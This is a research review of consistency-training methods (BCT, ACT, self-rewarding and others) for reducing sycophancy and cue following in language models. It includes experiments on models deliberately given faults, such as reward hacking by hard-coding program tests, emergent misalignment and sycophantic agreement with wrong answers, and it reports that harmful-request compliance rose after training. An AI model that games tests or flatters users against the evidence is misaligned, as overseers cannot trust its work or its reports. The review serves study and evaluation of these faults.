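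If training fails to teach selectivity because its targets ignore the cue's value, better targets should help. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* tests this idea with two versions of BCT. Bayes-BCT draws its targets from the posterior in the example above. It updates the model's probabilities on the clean prompt by treating the suggestion as right with probability *r*. In that example, where the user suggests B, setting *r* = 0.7 would make B the target 64 percent of the time. Gold-gated BCT checks each target against the correct answer. It keeps a correct target, corrects a wrong one if the suggestion is right, and drops the question if both are wrong.

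The next table shows how much cue following fell on Gemma, in percentage points averaged over all four positions. The researchers called a method selective if wrong-cue following fell by at least 5 points and correct-cue following fell by no more than half as much.

| Version | Fall for wrong cues | Fall for correct cues |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 30 | 38 |
| Bayes-BCT, *r* = 0.5 | 23 | 31 |
| Bayes-BCT, *r* = 0.8 | 19 | 28 |
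| Gold-gated BCT | 23 | 24 |

The new targets preserved the model's use of correct suggestions only by weakening the training as a whole. Neither version clearly reduced how often Llama followed wrong cues. The researchers had predicted that both versions would be selective on Gemma, but neither was.

This is a weaker test of Bayesian targets than it appears, because each Bayes-BCT model trained with one fixed value of *r* and nothing in the prompts distinguished a well-informed user from a guesser. A model could therefore learn at most one weight for the cue. With *r* = 0.8, that weight was far too high for suggestions that were right only 20 percent of the time. A fairer test would vary the speaker's reliability between examples, state or imply it in the prompt, and set the targets to match.

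A control experiment raises a different doubt about BCT. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own clean answers, with no cues in the prompts. On Gemma, this alone produced two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue, so much of that gain had little to do with comparing cued and clean prompts. On Llama, the same training increased cue following.

### Training a model to resist and to accept

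Training against sycophancy can make models worse at revising their answers when the evidence justifies it, even when the training doesn't use consistency targets. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note that supported the right answer. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 71 percent of its correct answers when challenged and used the note to fix 61 percent of its wrong ones, averaged over four datasets.

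The researchers then used DPO to train the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this cut Llama's yielding by 33 percentage points and its use of reference notes by 54 points. On questions about obscure people and things, it cut yielding by 42 points but increased the use of notes by 10. The training achieved its aim in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 the model got worse at using at least one form of evidence.

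Training on both skills at once did better, but failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations. Three of the seven involved Qwen3 8B, which was the least likely to yield before training, at 17 percent, and so had the least room to improve.

The successful models may have learned only to trust anything that looks like a reference note, because every note supported the correct answer and every challenge named a wrong one. Ma and colleagues did not include false or conflicting notes, but they did vary who presented the evidence. Before training, all four models were less likely to correct themselves when the same text began with "I think". Llama 3.1 8B's correction rate fell from 61 to 54 percent and Qwen3 8B's from 54 to 40 percent. At that stage, the models were discounting evidence from users while giving in to their unsupported challenges.

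*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* describes similar results from other studies. Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on a target equivalent to BCT's, and the models then agreed less often with users who suggested the right answer. This makes it less likely that such training reduces the use of good advice only in very small models. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025) found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion, but that preference training could teach it when to accept persuasion.

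The training method may matter here. In one benchmark by Yang and Yeung (2026), preference training taught a model when to accept persuasion, while supervised fine-tuning on the same targets did not. Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were right half the time, and rewarded the correct answer whether or not it matched the suggestion. Their models maintained their performance when the suggestion was right. This reward encourages the model to use its own knowledge of the question, which a consistency target never does. However, it requires correct answers for the training questions, and one of the main attractions of consistency training was that it did not need them.

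Another possibility is to intervene while the model is answering. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) looks for a few directions in the activations that control a model's answer, its stated confidence and its caveats, and holds these near their values on a version of the prompt without the pressure. The paper reports that models from three families then resisted pressure and still responded to evidence, while neither steering the activations in a fixed direction nor training on outputs achieved both. The method has to process two versions of every prompt, and compressing it into a single pass loses some of the benefit. It also requires deciding which words to remove as pressure and which to keep as evidence, which for "I think the answer is B" depends on who is speaking.

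## Consistency training on a model that is already wrong

Consistency training takes its targets from the model itself, so it can pass on the model's errors. In the software release example, suppose a tester's bug report raises the model's estimate from 0.30 to only 0.37, when Bayes' rule gives 0.46. BCT then trains the model to answer 0.37 whatever the manager guesses. After training, the model's answers agree across prompts, but it still updates too little on the bug report.

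Methods that combine several answers can even increase the error rate. One example is a majority vote of three independent samples on a yes/no question, although the main study below doesn't use such a vote. If each sample is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8 percent of the time (21.6 percent with all three wrong plus 43.2 percent with exactly two wrong). If each sample is wrong 30 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 21.6 percent of the time. If a model learned to reproduce these votes exactly and then voted again, it would be wrong 71.6 percent of the time in the first case and 12.0 percent in the second. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. BCT copies one sampled answer instead, so in principle it leaves a 60 percent error rate unchanged.

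*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which a small Qwen model trained on its own majority answers to competition mathematics problems, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. During training, the share of samples that gave the most common answer rose to almost 1, while accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so voting is least reliable on the questions where a model most needs to improve.

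### Models with a deliberate fault

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They started with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion weights and trained each to have one of four faults at a time. They trained each of the five smaller models five times per fault and each of the two 70-billion-weight models once per fault, which gave 108 faulty models.

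| Fault | What the faulty models do | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploit flaws in how a task is scored, such as by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment | Give harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice | 18% |
| Sycophancy | Confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem | 78% |
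| Spurious correlation | Rate a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance | 40% |

The sycophantic models learned from only about 20 problems on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In the training data, the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. In the test, the models confirmed wrong answers too. They had learned to treat a user's answer as near-conclusive evidence, which was accurate for the training users but not for the test users.

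Five of the seven methods, all except BCT and ACT, produce new training targets. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log probability. Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways, and a separate ranking model picks one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model gives an equivalent one when it reasons step by step or replies in a structured format. In self-refinement, the model revises a draft. In self-rewarding, it scores its own answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score before the answer. Africa and Mani then fine-tuned each faulty model on its own targets.

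The table shows the average percentage-point change in each fault for models with up to 20 billion weights. The last row covers all methods and model sizes.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
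| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| *Runs in which the fault became less common* | 63% | 72% | 50% | 25% |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, and spurious correlations showed no consistent change. Africa and Mani report that sycophancy rose more often than it fell under every method. Under diverse decoding, the method closest to neutral, sycophancy fell in 42 percent of runs and was slightly lower on average. They don't report how many runs showed no change, and those runs would be counted among the ones where the fault didn't fall.

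The average rise in sycophancy under the first five methods also seems to come almost entirely from one model. In a separate comparison, these methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no assistant training before the researchers gave it the fault, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the assistant version. A 19.8-point rise in one of five models adds 4.0 points to the average, which rose by 4.1 in total. Africa and Mani conclude that ordinary assistant training protects against this effect, but they compared only one pair of models.

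BCT and ACT had the largest effects. Reward hacking fell in 19 of 20 runs with BCT and in all 20 with ACT, and emergent misalignment fell in 19 of 20 runs with each method. Sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs with ACT, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, and in seven of 20 with BCT, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

Some of the improvement may come from damage to the models' general abilities. After BCT the models scored 26 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25, and after ACT they scored 28. On a harder four-option science test they scored 1.5 and 5 percent, so they probably failed to give a usable answer to most questions. A model that can no longer write programs also can't hard-code their tests, so losing that ability would look like an improvement. Damage is a less likely explanation for the improvement on emergent misalignment, because that test discards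 incoherent responses. The size of the damage is unclear, because one of the paper's tables gives the other five methods average MMLU scores of about 52 percent, while another gives 25 to 42 percent for the same 482 runs.

### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani prove a proposition about methods that sample several answers independently and keep the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to show the fault as lower-scoring ones, drawing more samples never makes the selected answer less likely to show it. If higher-scoring answers are never more likely to show the fault, drawing more samples never makes the selected answer more likely to show it.

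The proof rests on the fact that the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that one score is at most *t*, then

$$P(\text{highest of } k \text{ scores} \le t) = F(t)^k \le F(t)$$

Selection therefore shifts probability towards higher scores. The fault rate after selection is the average of η over the shifted distribution, so selection can't lower it if η rises with the score.

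For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a low score and half a high one, and the fault appears in 20 percent of low-scoring answers and 60 percent of high-scoring ones. A single sample has the fault 40 percent of the time. The highest-scoring of three samples has a high score with probability 0.875, so it has the fault 55 percent of the time. If the two fault rates were swapped, choosing the highest-scoring sample would cut the rate to 25 percent, and if they were equal it would not change the rate.

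According to the proposition's heading, selection increases a fault if and only if the fault rises with the score, but the paper proves only the "if" part. Selection could also increase a fault that has a more complicated relationship with the score. The proposition doesn't apply to BCT or ACT, which don't choose among candidates.

### What the experiments point to instead

A developer could use the proposition as a test before training by sampling answers and checking whether the high-scoring ones are worse. When Africa and Mani did this, the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 points across the range of scores. In one case, it stayed between 47 and 56 percent. Selection should therefore have had little effect, but the fault rates changed by much more after training.

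They also varied the number of samples while training Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers to reward-hacking tasks. With one sample, there is nothing to select from, but training still reduced the fault more than it did with 16 samples under all three methods they tried. Self-rewarding, for example, reportedly reduced it by 22 percent with one sample and 7 percent with 16.

As a further control, they fine-tuned four of the models on the single answer each gave when it always chose the most probable next token. Reward hacking fell in 70 percent of runs and emergent misalignment in 80 percent, with average changes of −7.1 and −0.8 points. So fine-tuning a model on its own outputs can weaken a fault without any comparison between answers. Africa and Mani attribute most of their results to training on targets that, as a whole, differ from what the model would normally write, as these answers do. They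 concede that they don't have a complete causal account.

Sycophancy changed by only −0.7 points under this control, so the control doesn't explain the rise in sycophancy. Africa and Mani therefore attribute the rise to the selection step, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of their evidence. Their scores were about as uninformative for sycophancy as for reward hacking. Self-refinement and self-rewarding had the largest average rises among the first five methods, but each produces one final answer per prompt, so they have no candidates to choose from. Diverse decoding does choose among candidates, and its average fell. Only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did in a direct comparison. Most of the other methods also differ from the control in how randomly they sample.

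They suggest a more general reason why the faults behave differently. Sycophantic answers follow a stable template of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking takes many forms, so training for agreement might strengthen sycophancy and weaken reward hacking. As evidence, they compared the targets produced by an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The KL divergence between the two models' targets was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. But agreement between two models is only an indirect measure of how stable a behaviour is within one of them. A better test would measure each model's stability before training and use it to predict the change.

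### Why BCT reduced sycophancy in other studies

In ordinary models such as GPT-3.5 and Gemma, BCT reduced sycophancy, sometimes by a lot. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Theirs were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts often had the same fault, whereas an ordinary model usually answers a clean prompt well. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* openly relies on the model already answering clean prompts well. It describes the training as making existing good behaviour more robust without teaching new behaviour.

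BCT moves the fault rate on cued prompts toward the rate on clean ones. Suppose a fault appears in 80 percent of answers to cued prompts and 10 percent of answers to clean ones. If BCT works perfectly, the cued rate falls to 10 percent. If the fault is equally common on both prompts, the cued rate stays the same, and if it is more common on the clean prompt, the cued rate rises.

A fault that appears mainly under particular prompts is therefore a good target for consistency training. In *sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, Gautam and Shah applied consistency training to models that still behaved badly under certain instructions. Afterwards, the models gave misaligned answers about 11 to 17 percent of the time when a system prompt told them to be malicious and evil. The original models, which had none of this training, averaged 60 percent under the same prompt.

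However, the explanation doesn't fit Africa and Mani's example of a sycophancy pair. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the cued prompt, the user proposes 14 and asks whether it is right. The clean prompt contains no proposed answer for the model to agree with, so the training target should be a calculation that arrives at 7. Even a wrong calculation would usually contradict the user, so BCT on such pairs ought to reduce sycophancy.

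The implementation may have caused the rise. The main text describes training on the answer to the clean prompt, but the loss in the appendix compares only the tokens that both sequences end with. If those sequences contain only the prompts, the loss compares almost nothing except formatting for the pair above. The damage to the models' other abilities could also have made them worse at checking arithmetic. And BCT's result could be due to chance, so there may have been no real rise.

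The studies also measure sycophancy differently. Africa and Mani use GPT-4o to judge whether a free-text reply agrees with the user or corrects them, and the judge must put even a confused reply in one of these two categories. The studies of ordinary models mostly count how often the model picks a suggested wrong option in multiple-choice questions. Some, such as the one by Gautam and colleagues, use the biased reasoning rate, which subtracts the clean-prompt rate and so can hide an error that the model makes on both prompts. If a model picks the wrong option 60 percent of the time without the cue and 80 percent with it, the difference is 20 points. If training raises the rate without the cue to 80 percent as well, the difference drops to zero even though the model is wrong more often.

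The main measure in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* also leaves out existing errors, because it covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. In that study, all four methods worked on the trained cue in ordinary assistant models, which supports the idea that the starting model matters. But the study doesn't replicate the experiments on deliberately faulty models, and nobody else seems to have repeated them. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites those experiments as evidence that consistency training can worsen existing faults, but Africa co-wrote that paper too.

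### Checking the clean answers first

One response to these risks is to check the model's clean answers before training on them. BCT makes this easy because its targets are ordinary text that exists before training begins. A reviewer could read a sample, remove bad answers and abandon the training if too many were bad. Even a brief review would catch a model that hard-codes the tests in three quarters of its programs.

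This check requires a reviewer who knows the right answers, which gives up much of the appeal of consistency training. Reviewers would also struggle to spot errors of degree. An answer of 0.37 after the bug report looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how often such reports precede a delay. Likewise, a reviewer who sees one sampled answer per question can't tell whether the model is wrong on that question 60 percent of the time or 30 percent, although a majority vote makes the model worse in the first case and better in the second.

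Some faults don't appear in clean answers. A sycophantic model may calculate greatest common divisors correctly when nobody suggests an answer, so its clean answers would pass the review. A reviewer would also have to test it on prompts where the user suggests an answer, including some where the suggestion is right.

Consistency training can also create new problems. Africa and Mani tested their models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how far a model complies with harmful requests. The average score before consistency training was 0.003, so a review of the models' refusals at that point would have found almost nothing wrong. After training the average was 0.113, and the score had risen in 489 of 494 runs. In one passage of the appendix they treat this rise as an improvement in safety, but elsewhere they state that lower scores are safer.

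Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards. The second test should use the model the developer plans to release, because results from smaller models may not carry over. In their experiments, reward hacking mostly fell in the smaller models but rose in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points. Those ten runs covered only the first five methods.
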